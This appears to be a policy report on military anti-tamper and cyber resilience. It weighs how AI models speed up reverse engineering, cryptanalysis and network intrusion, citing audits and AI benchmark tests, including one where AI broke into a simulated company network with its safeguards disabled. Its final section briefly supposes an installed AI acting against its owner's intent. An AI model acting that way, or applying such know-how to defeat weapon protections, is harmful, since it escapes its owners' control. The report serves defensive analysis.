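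GAO's *Critical Technologies* (2015) listed anti-tamper as one of eight government programs for protecting sensitive technology. It reported progress in all eight but recommended better collaboration among them. In December 2020, GAO's website still had a page, *Ensuring the Effective Protection of Technologies Critical to U.S. National Security Interests*, that called for better coordination of anti-tamper work and for metrics to assess recent improvements. According to HSToday, a broader GAO report in January 2021 found that the Defense Department had not decided how to measure the protection of its critical technologies or which organization would oversee future efforts.

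Apart from GAO's separate audits of weapon cybersecurity, there appears to be no later public audit of this subject. None counts the weapons that have anti-tamper protection or reports how they performed in testing, so outsiders can't establish how much of the present fleet is adequately protected. The department may know from its classified records, but as of early 2021 it had not settled on a way to measure this.

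### Weapons older than the policy

The largest gap may be in weapons designed before the policy existed. The 2000 guidelines required anti-tamper planning for new programs. They exempted weapons already in service and those past Milestone II, which was then the decision to begin full development, because protection "may be difficult or impossible to retrofit". The official responsible for a program could still require protection.

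Even for these older weapons, a program has to consider anti-tamper protection when it upgrades one or when the United States proposes to sell one abroad. The 2015 directive also covers gifts and sales of surplus equipment that contains CPI.

An old missile that simply remains in American service may go through neither event. For newer weapons, the Department of Defense's 2014 criteria called for programs to reconsider their protection plans every 12 to 18 months while the weapon was in use, but this helps only if the program has a plan.

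As a result, a missile sold to an ally may have better protection than the same model in an American squadron. One program in the 2004 audit had just received approval to begin development when the policy appeared, and its officials thought it was too late to add protection. They obtained an interim waiver and planned to add anti-tamper measures only if the government approved the system for export. But an enemy can also recover weapons that US forces lose in combat, and those may be the less protected version.

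Upgrades close this gap slowly. If the United States had 4,000 older missiles and added protection to 400 a year, 2,000 would still be unprotected after five years. If both versions use the same tracking algorithm, an enemy that recovers an unprotected missile can get the algorithm without having to defeat the new protection. If the upgrade also introduces a new algorithm, the protection is useful from the first delivery because the older missiles don't contain that algorithm.

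## Estimating how much AI shortens reverse engineering

Most weapons programs' delay estimates assume that people would do the reverse engineering. AI can now do some of it, but how much time this saves depends on whether it speeds up extraction or analysis. Extraction means getting the software or circuit design out of the device, which can involve opening a housing, removing a coating and recovering a key. Analysis means working out what the extracted material does.

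Extraction mostly takes place in a laboratory, on samples that a technician can ruin. Analysis is done largely on a computer, where an AI can work day and night and make as many copies of the file as it needs. Nearly all published tests of AI in reverse engineering concern analysis and start with a file that somebody has already extracted.

The tests also differ in what they give the AI. Source code is the easiest to understand, a plain binary is harder, and an obfuscated binary is harder still. The obfuscated binary is closest to what a well-protected missile would contain.

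### Turning binaries back into readable code

Decompilation turns a binary back into readable source-like code. *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026) describes the two usual scores, which are how often the recovered code compiles and how often it then produces the right outputs. The second is the better measure because code can compile and still do the wrong thing.

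An early marker is LLM4Decompile, a family of language models that researchers released in 2024 to turn machine code back into the C programming language. *SK2Decompile* (2025) compares it with two newer systems on plain binaries made from short programming exercises. The table gives the share of exercises for which the recovered code ran correctly:

| System | Unoptimized binaries | Most heavily optimized binaries | Average over four levels |
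|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4Decompile | 67.1% | 28.3% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67.1% | 49.6% | 56.8% |
| SK2Decompile | 86.6% | 57.5% | 69.0% |

A compiler optimizes a program by rearranging it to run faster, which removes traces of how the programmer organized it. Commercial and military software is usually optimized, so the averages probably overstate how well these systems would perform on it. On a second set of exercises, SK2Decompile averaged 59.6 percent.

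Other scores may be too low. *ExeBench-FHD* (2026) notes that a standard decompilation test leaves out information found in real binaries, such as the constants a function reads. Restoring it raised the score of GPT 6 Sol, a model from the American company OpenAI, by up to 26.5 percent on the affected functions. A laboratory with a missile's complete binary would have this information.

### Understanding a whole program

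An enemy who wants to build a better decoy needs to understand the tracking algorithm, and correct decompiled code is only a start. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested understanding directly by giving nine AI models two small plain binaries from an earlier study of 48 human analysts. One was a server with its own communication protocol, and the other was an encrypted file manager. Like the human analysts, the models could examine the code but not run it. Each model tried each binary five times, and a separate AI graded its written explanation on seven points.

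Two American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and one Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, matched the best human analysts on both programs. The researchers counted a model as matching if they could statistically rule out that it was more than one point worse. The other six models did well less consistently. Doria and colleagues describe the AI's speed as an "enormous advantage", but a test on two small programs can't establish how much time AI would save on a weapon.

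Larger programs can exceed these models' working memory. The best models fetched code from all over the binary and rarely went back to it, so they had to hold a great deal in memory at once. The researchers checked whether 4,000 real binaries would fit in a memory of a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Depending on the group of binaries, between 1.9 and 39.1 percent didn't fit even after decompilation. A laboratory could divide a large program into pieces, but the AI would then need a reliable way to keep track of what it has learned.

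Human experts still did much better than AI models in a test of programs that use encryption. *CREBench* (2026) describes 432 challenges built from 48 standard cryptographic algorithms, in which eight models had to identify the algorithm, find the key, rewrite the code and recover a hidden string. The best model scored 64 out of 100, against 92 for human experts. These results date from April, six months before Doria and colleagues published, so newer models may explain part of the difference between the two results. The tasks also differed, and *CREBench* was not designed to test obfuscation.

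Spending more on computing may not make up for a model's weaknesses in reverse engineering. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families on 88 binaries from hacking contests and recorded how far each attempt got. On hard binaries, the models usually recovered the program's structure but failed to understand its algorithm or the conditions a correct input had to meet. A bigger budget or more reasoning effort turned few of these failures into successes. The models could also recite some contest answers from memory, which would not help with a missile whose software has never been public.

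### Protected programs and firmware

Evidence on AI reverse engineering is thinnest for obfuscated software, where a weapon program needs it most. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026), a review from April, concludes that obfuscation still hinders AI agents, especially when the technique is unfamiliar, but notes that many researchers leave obfuscated binaries out of their tests. Because of this gap, and because models have improved since April, a program can't use the public results to estimate how many months its obfuscation would add against a current model.

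Firmware adds its own difficulties. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (2025) describes handing the whole analysis to language models, which can change direction when a file contains a clue, whereas older tools follow a fixed sequence. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes using agents to look for flaws in small but real firmware images, starting after the images have been extracted. In one case, an agent reported a flaw in a device's Bluetooth encryption because the stored keys were blank. The agent identified the error only after a person had it check how the device behaved. The firmware also exceeded the agent's working memory.

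When AI analyzes firmware, people still have to sort its real discoveries from false ones, and they sometimes need a working device to do it. This would be harder for a laboratory with one damaged missile than for one with twenty.

### Finding flaws and breaking into networks

AI has made faster progress at finding flaws, partly because it is often given easier material to analyze. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 flaws the organizers had planted in widely used software and fixed 43 of them. The systems worked mostly from source code, which a foreign laboratory doesn't get with a captured missile.

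Newer models are considerably better. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, reports that this OpenAI model averaged 100 percent on Irregular's individual tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular judged that the newer model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

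In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of whether AI could break into a whole network. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network whose design had passed a security review and in which nobody had deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took five hours, according to the headline of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), and its median cost was $168, according to AISI's blog post *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

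The test conditions favored the attacker. AISI turned off the models' safeguards. According to its blog post, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI tested the models on a company network, not a weapon, so the result is not evidence that they could get software out of a sealed chip or understand an obfuscated binary.

The result still matters for reverse engineering because contractors also have networks. If a missile's manufacturer stores the source code on its network, an intruder who copies the code can skip extraction and most of the decompilation, so the missile's housing and coating would add no delay.

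### Reading a chip from pictures

Some secrets are in the hardware, such as the circuit of the invented missile's custom radar chip. To recover it, a laboratory would have to remove the chip's package, strip the chip layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. Software would then trace the wires in the pictures, identify the logic gates and list how they connect. Analysts would use this list to work out what the circuit does.

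Machine learning helps mainly after the microscope images have been taken. It can separate wires from noise, recognize common types of gate and suggest which groups of gates form a larger unit, such as a multiplier. Researchers mostly report how accurate their software is rather than how many weeks it saves, so the speed-up is hard to estimate.

The physical work sets a minimum time. Suppose the chip is 10 millimeters square and the microscope records one point every 10 nanometers. Each layer has a million rows of a million points, or 10¹² points. At ten million points a second, one layer takes about 28 hours and ten layers take nearly 12 days, not counting the time to strip and clean each layer. If better software could read images with points 20 nanometers apart, the microscope would need a quarter as many points and could image all ten layers in about three days. Machine learning can thus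 shorten extraction a little, but it can't restore a layer that a technician has polished away by mistake.

Machine learning is also an established way to recover keys. Neural networks can help infer a key from recordings of a chip's power use, sometimes from fewer recordings than older statistical methods need. An attacker still has to reach the chip and make the recordings, which coatings and sensors are meant to obstruct.

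### What recent AI results in cryptography mean for weapon software

If an AI could break the mathematics of encryption or signatures, an enemy might not need to recover a key from the chip. The consequences would depend on which kind it broke. A weapon typically encrypts its software with a cipher such as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which has a single secret key. In RSA, a common signature method, the public key contains a very large number that is the product of two primes. Anyone who can factor that number into those primes can calculate the private key.

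On September 19, 2026, Weis (2026) announced in *RSA-896* that an 896-bit RSA number had been factored with Claude. It was the second factoring record in 16 days (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the work took ten days and about 30 years of processor time on GPUs, the chips used for AI. That implies roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. Claude adapted existing factoring software, so the record does not reflect a new mathematical weakness in RSA.

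The standard formula for the best known factoring method, without its smaller terms, gives a rough estimate of the work needed to factor larger keys. Compared with an 896-bit number, a 1,024-bit number needs about 30 times as much work, or about ten months on the same 1,100 GPUs, and a 2,048-bit number needs about 35 billion times as much. *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November the agents found ways to make attacks on 1,024-bit keys cheaper, including a cheaper way to forge signatures, but that keys of 2,048 bits and more remained secure.

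If a missile's secure boot relies on a 1,024-bit RSA key, an enemy who factored the key could sign altered software that every missile with that key would accept. Public sources don't show whether any fielded weapon still uses keys this short. Factoring would not let the enemy decrypt software protected with AES, unless the missile received its AES key in a message protected by a weak RSA key.

AI has also found new mathematical attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes three that bear on weapon software to different degrees:

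- **HAWK.** In about 60 hours, Claude cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version of this proposed signature method from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. HAWK was still a candidate for standardization, so nobody had to replace it in the field.
- **AES.** Claude made the best attack on a weakened version, with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, 200 to 800 times faster. The attack needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which is far beyond any laboratory, and it does not work on the full cipher.
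- **LEA.** This cipher is for small, low-power devices. Claude found an attack on 13 of its 24 rounds that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher remains unbroken.

The LEA result may be the most relevant to embedded computers in weapons, where designers sometimes choose lighter encryption because it runs faster. Anthropic warns that many ciphers in use have had less scrutiny than they deserve. A weapons program that picked an unusual cipher for its speed has less reason to trust its encryption than one that uses AES.

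On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. They recommended moving to these standards faster. The standards replace methods for signatures and for exchanging keys, so the flaws are more likely to affect signed software than software encrypted with AES, but the statement does not confirm this. Outsiders cannot use the statement to determine whether a particular weapon is at risk or how many months of protection would be lost.

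Weapons may be unable to change cryptographic methods. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems, which include computers built into weapons, to speed up the same move. An agency deadline for the new methods was due on January 1, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. In *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, gHale (2026) reports the agency's advice to prioritize firmware signatures and the permanent hardware that checks them, because owners may find them "difficult or impossible to update". Keenan Skelly, a security executive quoted there, considered the public alarm exaggerated but also singled out this equipment. If a missile's processor permanently stores the hash of an RSA public key, the depot may have to replace the processor.

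### A revised time estimate

Suppose a laboratory without AI would need 12 months to extract a missile's software and 36 months to analyze it. If AI makes the analysis ten times as fast and leaves extraction alone, the total falls from 48 months to 15.6:

12 + 36 ÷ 10 = 15.6

The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, since no published test measures the time saved on a protected weapon. Other assumptions give very different totals:

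| Case | Extraction (months) | Analysis without AI (months) | Speed-up of analysis | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12 | 36 | None | 48 |
| Modest help | 12 | 36 | 2 times | 30 |
| Original example | 12 | 36 | 10 times | 15.6 |
| Extreme help | 12 | 36 | 100 times | 12.4 |
| Twice as much obfuscation | 12 | 72 | 10 times | 19.2 |
| Extraction twice as hard | 24 | 36 | 10 times | 27.6 |
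| Extraction takes most of the time | 36 | 12 | 10 times | 37.2 |
| Binary stolen from a contractor | 0 | 36 | 10 times | 3.6 |

Even a hundredfold speed-up in analysis can't bring the total below the 12 months that extraction takes. Doubling the analysis time would add 36 months against human analysts, but only 3.6 months against AI that works ten times faster. Doubling the extraction time adds 12 months in either case. If AI mostly speeds up analysis, a program with money for one more measure should usually spend it on making extraction harder, unless a readable copy of the software is easier to get elsewhere.

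AI can also change which route is shortest. Opening the invented missile's seeker took 36 months, including six to understand the program. Making that step ten times faster saves 5.4 months and leaves 30.6. Working out the algorithm from the seeker's behavior took 48 months, 12 to build a test rig and 36 to run experiments. If AI could cut the experiments to 3.6 months, perhaps by running most of them in simulation, that route would take 15.6 months and become the shortest. The coating and the protected key would then no longer determine the delay.

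The saving could be smaller. If AI couldn't help with a fifth of the 36 months of analysis, that fifth would still take 7.2 months and the total would be 22.1 months. People may also have to check the results. Anthropic's AI found its AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. If checking took four times as long as the AI's own 3.6 months of analysis, the total would rise to 30 months, the same as if AI had only doubled the speed. A weapons laboratory might check results faster, because it could test a proposed decoy against the captured seeker. The HAWK attack was similarly easy to check, because the researchers could run it.

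The speed-up will probably grow while the laboratory works. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks AI could do with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten that projection, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length would grow about sixfold during 12 months of extraction. Analysis would not necessarily become six times faster, and AISI calls the measure inexact because AI fails at some tasks that people do quickly. Still, an adversary would likely analyze a missile's software with a more capable model than the best one planners can test it against today.

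A foreign laboratory might not want to send captured software to an American AI company, which could notice. It could instead run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. AISI found that in 2025 open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in its internal cybersecurity tests. It found that the gap later narrowed, but did not assume that open-weight models would match the leading models' most recent jumps. If extraction takes 12 months anyway, a lag of under a year gives little protection. Kimi K3, one of the three models that matched the best human analysts, is open-weight.

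### Using AI to test protections before fielding

A missile program can try the same models on its own software before an enemy does. Before production, engineers could give an AI the finished binary without the source code and measure how long it takes to explain the tracking algorithm. They already know how the algorithm works, so they can check the AI's answer much faster than an enemy could. If the AI succeeds in an afternoon, they can change the obfuscation while that is still cheap.

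AI could also run the repeated trials that would be too expensive with hired attack teams. AISI ran its network test 12 times with one model. A weapon program that ran 50 AI attempts on its binary could measure the range of times taken to break the protection and how often it failed early. All 50 attempts might miss the same weakness, though, so the program would still need human testers and more than one model.

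There is already some evidence that defenders benefit. AISI spent two weeks using leading models to look for setup mistakes in a test copy of its research platform. Its staff found and fixed several problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. The weakness in HAWK was also found during public review, before anyone relied on the method.

Weapon programs have obstacles that these examples didn't. They would need to run the models on computers cleared for classified work, or the test could leak the software. They may also discover just before production that a chip has a flaw nobody can patch. A test before fielding covers only the models available at the time, while an enemy can save the extracted binary and try again with each new model. The program would have to repeat the test throughout the missile's service life, with enough money set aside and enough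 spare processing power in the design to act on a bad result.

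## Checking whether the system resists attack over a network

Testing a missile's binary against AI can show how long the tracking algorithm might stay secret after capture, but not whether an intruder could get into missiles still in service through a maintenance computer or a radio link. The Defense Department treats protection against such intrusions as a separate discipline, cyber resilience, with its own rules, offices and tests.

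Cyber resilience is a system's ability to resist attack through its software and connections, keep working during the attack and recover afterward. The department began to emphasize it because no system can be completely secure. A pilot can't switch off a hacked aircraft in flight the way a company can switch off an email server while its staff investigate. Engineers therefore identify the most important functions and give them backups or extra protection, so the weapon can keep working with reduced abilities.

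### How it differs from anti-tamper

| | Anti-tamper | Cyber resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Delay an adversary that wants to learn how CPI works | Keep the weapon working during an attack and restore it afterward |
| Assumed opponent | A foreign laboratory that has the weapon | A remote intruder, a visitor or an authorized user |
| Who is responsible | The executive agent, with each program doing the practical work | Each program, an official who accepts the remaining risk, and military test organizations |
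| Evidence | An approved plan and a report on whether the protections work | A record of security controls, and the results of attempts to break in |
| When testing happens | Before production and before export | During development, late in development, and ideally throughout the weapon's service |

The department uses the term "near-sider" for a visitor who has physical access to a system but no authority to use it, such as a person touring a Navy ship. Of the three opponents in the cyber resilience column, the near-sider is closest to the one anti-tamper is designed to stop, but has only minutes with the equipment, while that opponent has years to study it in a laboratory.

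Anti-tamper has an executive agent, but no single official has a similar role in cyber resilience. *Cybersecurity of Air Force Weapon Systems* (Snyder, Powers and colleagues, 2015), a study by the research organization RAND, found that many poorly coordinated organizations shared control and accountability. It also found that the policies suited a simpler and more predictable world than the one the Air Force faced, and that nobody monitored cybersecurity continuously over a weapon's whole life. A later RAND study, *Enhancing Cybersecurity and Cyber Resiliency of Weapon Systems* (Snyder and Heitzenrater), still identified gaps in how engineers design weapons for cyber resilience and maintain that resilience in service.

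### What testers found between 2012 and 2017

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) is the most detailed public account of how well weapons resist intruders. GAO reviewed reports on selected weapons under development that the Defense Department's own teams had tested between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed officials from nine programs. It concluded that nearly all the major programs that went through operational testing in those years had flaws that could stop the weapon from doing its job.

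Each of GAO's examples comes from a particular weapon system, which GAO didn't name. In one test, two people got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several programs had installed commercial or open-source software without changing the default passwords, so testers could look them up online.

Once inside, teams could often move through the system and give themselves more privileges. One took over the operators' terminals, saw what the operators saw and could manipulate the system. Another displayed a message on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. A third downloaded 100 gigabytes of data. Some systems did better, including one that kept out remote users but not insiders or near-siders.

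Operators often didn't notice the test teams' attacks. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went undetected even though it deliberately made its activity easy to notice. A third rebooted the system to imitate an attack, but the operators didn't suspect one because unexplained crashes were normal. In another test, intrusion-detection software correctly raised a warning, but the operators ignored it because the indicator was always red.

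Telling the operators about an attack didn't always help either. In one case they tried to block the testers, who easily got around the block. In another, the operators needed outside help to restore the weapon.

Programs had also left known flaws in place. One had corrected only 1 of the 20 that an earlier assessment had identified, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again. Program officials said they had worked out a solution but hadn't put it in place because of a contractor error. This weakens the defense that programs can still fix flaws found in testing before a weapon reaches the troops.

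### Whether the tests were realistic

Some program officials argued that the tests were unrealistic because testers received more information and access than an adversary would have. Others complained that testers had asked for design details, so the program office was in effect pointing out its own weaknesses. Test organizations and the National Security Agency rejected these objections. They answered that an adversary isn't limited to a short visit and a small budget, and that the extra access lets a test team imitate a more capable opponent in the time available.

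The officials had a point about speed, since the hour a team needs to get in when it starts with design documents doesn't show how long an outsider would take. But a default password that anyone can look up is a flaw whatever else the testers know, and several teams got past the security controls with free software from the internet.

One test official thought break-in times were of little use. An adversary may spend months or years trying to get in, so it hardly matters whether a password holds for a few hours or a few days. Anti-tamper planners count time because their protection succeeds if it outlasts the technology's value. But on a networked weapon, the protection must hold, or the operators must notice and respond to attacks, for as long as the weapon is in service.

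The restrictions on testers probably bias the results in the opposite direction from the one that program officials complained about:

- **Time.** Most assessments lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and outside events cut one short at 41 hours. Teams looked for the easiest way in and didn't try to find every flaw.
- **Skill.** The reports GAO reviewed mostly imitated opponents with basic to moderate abilities. AI systems have since broken into a hardened simulated company network in every run they completed, so this is a low standard now.
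- **Forbidden networks.** One weapon used its contractor's corporate network, which the team was not allowed to attack. Another team could not attack through classified networks.
- **Missing parts.** Tests generally left out the computers that control physical equipment, such as a ship's engines, and didn't cover counterfeit components. Some teams had to simulate the weapon's connections to other systems.

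Safety also limits testing. Scanning a system is a basic first step for an attacker, yet it made parts of some weapon systems shut down, and one team had to stop its test for safety reasons after a scan. Fragility that forces a test to end early is a serious finding.

GAO also met officials who were confident in the security of weapons that nobody had tested. Staff at one defense agency could list the security controls they had installed but had no test results. An attacker can get in through a radio or radar receiver or a USB drive, but several program officials thought their weapons were safer than ordinary computers because they usually had no direct connection to the internet.

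GAO selected the reports and interviewed only nine programs, so its sample can't give an exact failure rate. Its conclusion that serious flaws were common is much more reliable, because the Defense Department's test office had also reported in 2017 that tests consistently found such flaws.

### What improved after 2018

The department had started to change its rules before the audit came out. It had issued or revised at least 15 policies and guides since 2014, and in 2015 it expanded a mandatory survivability requirement to cover operating under cyber attack. Test officials said that before about 2014, program offices had tried to avoid cybersecurity assessments by arguing that they had no cybersecurity requirements to meet.

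*DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture* (Edwards, 2019) describes the Pentagon test office's report for fiscal 2018. The office found that red teams, the groups that imitate attackers, had more difficulty than before getting past the department's network defenses, but it estimated that adversaries were improving at least as fast.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found that weapon programs had better access to experts than before, and that the selected programs had done or planned more testing during development than earlier ones. Contracts were now the weak point, because a contractor has to deliver only what its contract requires. GAO found that some contracts had no cybersecurity requirements when the government signed them, and that only vague ones were added later.

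Defense Daily reported on GAO's review of five programs: a radar, an anti-jamming device, a ship, a ground vehicle and a missile. Three of the contracts had no cybersecurity requirements when they were signed, and none of the five had criteria for deciding whether the finished product met the requirements. According to HSToday, contractors told GAO that requests for bids commonly included phrases such as "be cyber resilient", which gave them no idea what to design.

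A usable requirement for the invented missile might be that its seeker must reject any software without a valid signature. Testers would try to load 1,000 altered versions before the government accepted delivery. The contractor can design to this requirement, and both sides can tell whether the missile passed. In 2021, only the Air Force had guidance on writing such requirements into contracts, according to Nextgov's *Air Force Only Service to Develop Cybersecurity Requirements for Weapon Systems Contracts* (2021).

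### The latest test results

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees realistic testing of major US weapons and reports the results to Congress. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E judged 6 of 12 systems survivable in fiscal 2025 (50 percent), which looks like a big improvement over the previous nine years, when it judged 40 of 132 survivable (30 percent). Of the other six systems in fiscal 2025, it found four not survivable and two partly survivable, mainly because they were vulnerable to cyber attack.

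Twelve systems are too few to establish a trend. If each had the earlier 30 percent chance of passing, six or more would pass about 12 percent of the time. The office also tests a different mix of weapons every year, and its verdict covers threats such as missiles and jamming as well as hackers.

The tests still have gaps. DOT&E rated the testing of 16 of 26 systems as adequate, six as partly adequate and four as inadequate. The limitations it listed include networks and subsystems that were "off-limits to cyber testing", the same restriction GAO described in 2018. DOT&E recommended collecting cyber data while weapons are in service, and checking the suppliers and facilities that produce the weapons' software.

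Cyber tests can also come late in a weapon's life. The Navy's LRASM anti-ship missile grew out of an urgent request in 2008. Testers examined the current version for cyber weaknesses in May 2025, and the final test, in which a team acts as an adversary, was due in the last three months of that year. By then the Navy was already fielding the missile. If testers find a flaw at that stage, crews may have to send missiles back for repair.

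The department now has fewer people to supervise such tests. A GAO report in June 2026 found that staff cuts since May 2025 had limited how deeply and broadly DOT&E could oversee weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Each remaining staff member oversees more programs, often outside their own field. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it identified no confirmed case, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Reduced oversight would also make a higher share of passing grades in later years harder to interpret, because testers may have found fewer problems.

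### Zero trust and older hardware

The teams in GAO's 2018 audit could often take over a system after getting past its first barrier, because the parts inside accepted one another's requests without checking them. Under an approach to security called zero trust, the system checks every request for access, including those from people and machines already on the network. In the invented missile, a depot computer would have to prove its identity and its authority for each file it loaded into the seeker, even after a technician had logged in.

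The Pentagon has made slower progress on zero trust for weapons than for ordinary computer systems. Slides by Resnick (2025), then of the department's zero trust office, list guidance as finished for ordinary computer systems and for operational technology (computers that control physical equipment), but as due "soon" for weapon systems. In December 2025, Resnick expected an updated strategy covering more than information technology around March 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon plans to publish zero trust strategy 2.0 in early 2026* (2025). On April 30, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and several departments published a guide to zero trust in operational technology.

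Weapons still have to be changed to follow the guide. An opinion article in DefenseScoop quotes Resnick suggesting fiscal 2035 "and beyond" for zero trust in the operational technology inside weapons. "We are far away," he said. A missile that enters service in 2027 could therefore go eight years or more without zero trust.

The delay is understandable because each check takes processing time, and a seeker that updates its aim 100 times a second may have none to spare. The designers also have to decide what happens if a check fails in combat, since a missile that rejects a genuine target update may miss. Zero trust therefore suits the connection between a missile and its depot better than the last seconds of flight.

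Older weapons are the hardest to change. GAO warned in 2018 that the Defense Department probably had a whole generation of systems designed without enough attention to cybersecurity, and that connecting a new weapon to an old one could put the new one at risk. In its fiscal 2019 budget, the U.S. Air Force funded one project to develop ways of rapidly updating components in future weapons and another to design fixes for known flaws in weapons already in service.

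In September 2026, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the defense of the Pentagon's networks, warned that decades of delayed maintenance had left them in "potential peril" in the age of AI (*Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'*, 2026). Weapons connect to those networks. On December 3, Bernstein reported that defense leaders were trying to secure legacy hardware as part of a department-wide push (*Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology*, 2026).

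### Where the two disciplines help each other

Secure boot stops altered software from starting, whether an export customer or an intruder made the change. A program can therefore pay for it once and count it in both its anti-tamper plan and its cybersecurity plan.

Encrypting the messages between a weapon's components can also protect against both network attacks and physical tampering. GAO described one system that gave each user only the access their job required but left its internal messages unencrypted. An ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password in those messages and log in with the administrator's powers. Someone who had captured the system could have read the same messages in a laboratory.

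Anti-tamper also delays remote attacks that attackers develop by studying a physical sample. GAO cites researchers who studied a Jeep Cherokee, including its software and the internal network that connects its controls. In 2015 they gained remote access to the car through an internet-connected component, shut off the engine and controlled the brakes. The attack required an understanding of the car's design but no physical access to the car they attacked.

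Network security in turn protects the secrets. The most direct way to get the invented missile's algorithm was through its test equipment, and an intruder who reached that equipment over a network might copy the program without touching a missile.

### Where they get in each other's way

An engineer investigating a suspected intrusion wants to read the missile's memory, copy its software and see what each component is doing, and so does a foreign laboratory. A seal, an encrypted memory or a disabled test connection affects both in the same way, so a protection that works well against the laboratory also makes the engineer's job harder. These conflicts follow from how the protections work, but there is no public count of how often they have delayed a repair or hidden an attack.

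Anti-tamper protection hinders monitoring first. The Air Force has teams that defend the weapons of individual wings, and *Wing-Level Mission Assurance for a Cyber-Contested Environment* (Snyder, Mayer and colleagues, 2021) recommended training them on the particular weapons they defend. Such a team can learn what normal activity looks like on a maintenance network, but it may be unable to see inside a sealed seeker or lack permission to know which protections the seeker contains. Still, anti-tamper doesn't explain most of the failures in GAO's audit. Several systems had recorded the testers' activity in logs that their operators could have read but didn't.

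The defender's own tools can also trigger the tamper sensors. If scanning can shut down an ordinary weapon system, it might make a protected one erase its keys. Testers could switch off the tamper response first, but the weapon they tested would then differ from the one in service. They would do better to test a few units with the response on and budget for reloading the keys.

Updates create a more regular conflict between fixing flaws quickly and testing the fixes fully. Officials from one program told GAO that they were supposed to install security fixes within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a fix could take months because a change to one part of a weapon can affect others. Some deployed weapons must return to certain places to be updated. Until a weapon is updated, attackers can use the published fix to find the flaw.

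Anti-tamper adds steps to this process. Engineers have to obfuscate the new version, calculate new reference values for the guards that check it, sign it, and confirm that the protections still work. Suppose ordinary testing takes three months, the extra steps take one month, and installing the fix across the fleet takes two. The last missile to be fixed has a publicly known flaw for six months instead of five. The difference is larger if the extra steps begin only after ordinary testing fails and the engineers have to start over.

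Programs can shorten the delay by separating the protected software from the rest. If only the tracking algorithm is obfuscated CPI, and it has a separate signature from the radio software, engineers can update the radio software without redoing the algorithm's protection. A program that obfuscates everything to be safe slows down fixes to the radio software, the part most exposed to intruders.

Investigating an attack afterward is even harder. If an intruder never changed the stored software, the only trace may be in working memory, and a tamper response that erases that memory destroys the evidence. The owner then has a missile that doesn't work and no way to tell whether the cause was an attack or a bad battery. In GAO's audit, operators mistook a deliberate reboot for one of the usual crashes.

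Engineers can reduce these conflicts if they plan for both opponents from the start. Attestation is especially useful because it lets the depot check which software started without having to read it. The seeker can also record errors, restarts and rejected commands in a signed log and send it outside the seal. The program can keep a few unsealed missiles in a guarded laboratory, where investigators can reproduce a fault and examine every component.

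None of these lets an investigator fully inspect a missile that an intruder may have altered. For that, the program needs an authorized way to open the missile without losing its contents, such as a maintenance code like those nuclear weapons have. The depot then has to protect the code, because a laboratory could use it to bypass the tamper response and an intruder could use it to bypass the software checks.

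## Judging each protection against an AI with network access

An AI working for a foreign government could use a stolen maintenance code to get past a missile's software checks. The threat could also be an AI that the owner installed, if it does something the owner didn't intend. For most protections, this difference matters less than where the AI is, because a signature check gives the same result for a file no matter who sent it.

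No defense or AI safety writer appears to have published an assessment of anti-tamper measures against an AI with network access. Several have written about parts of the problem, but the ratings in the table below are inferences from how each measure works.

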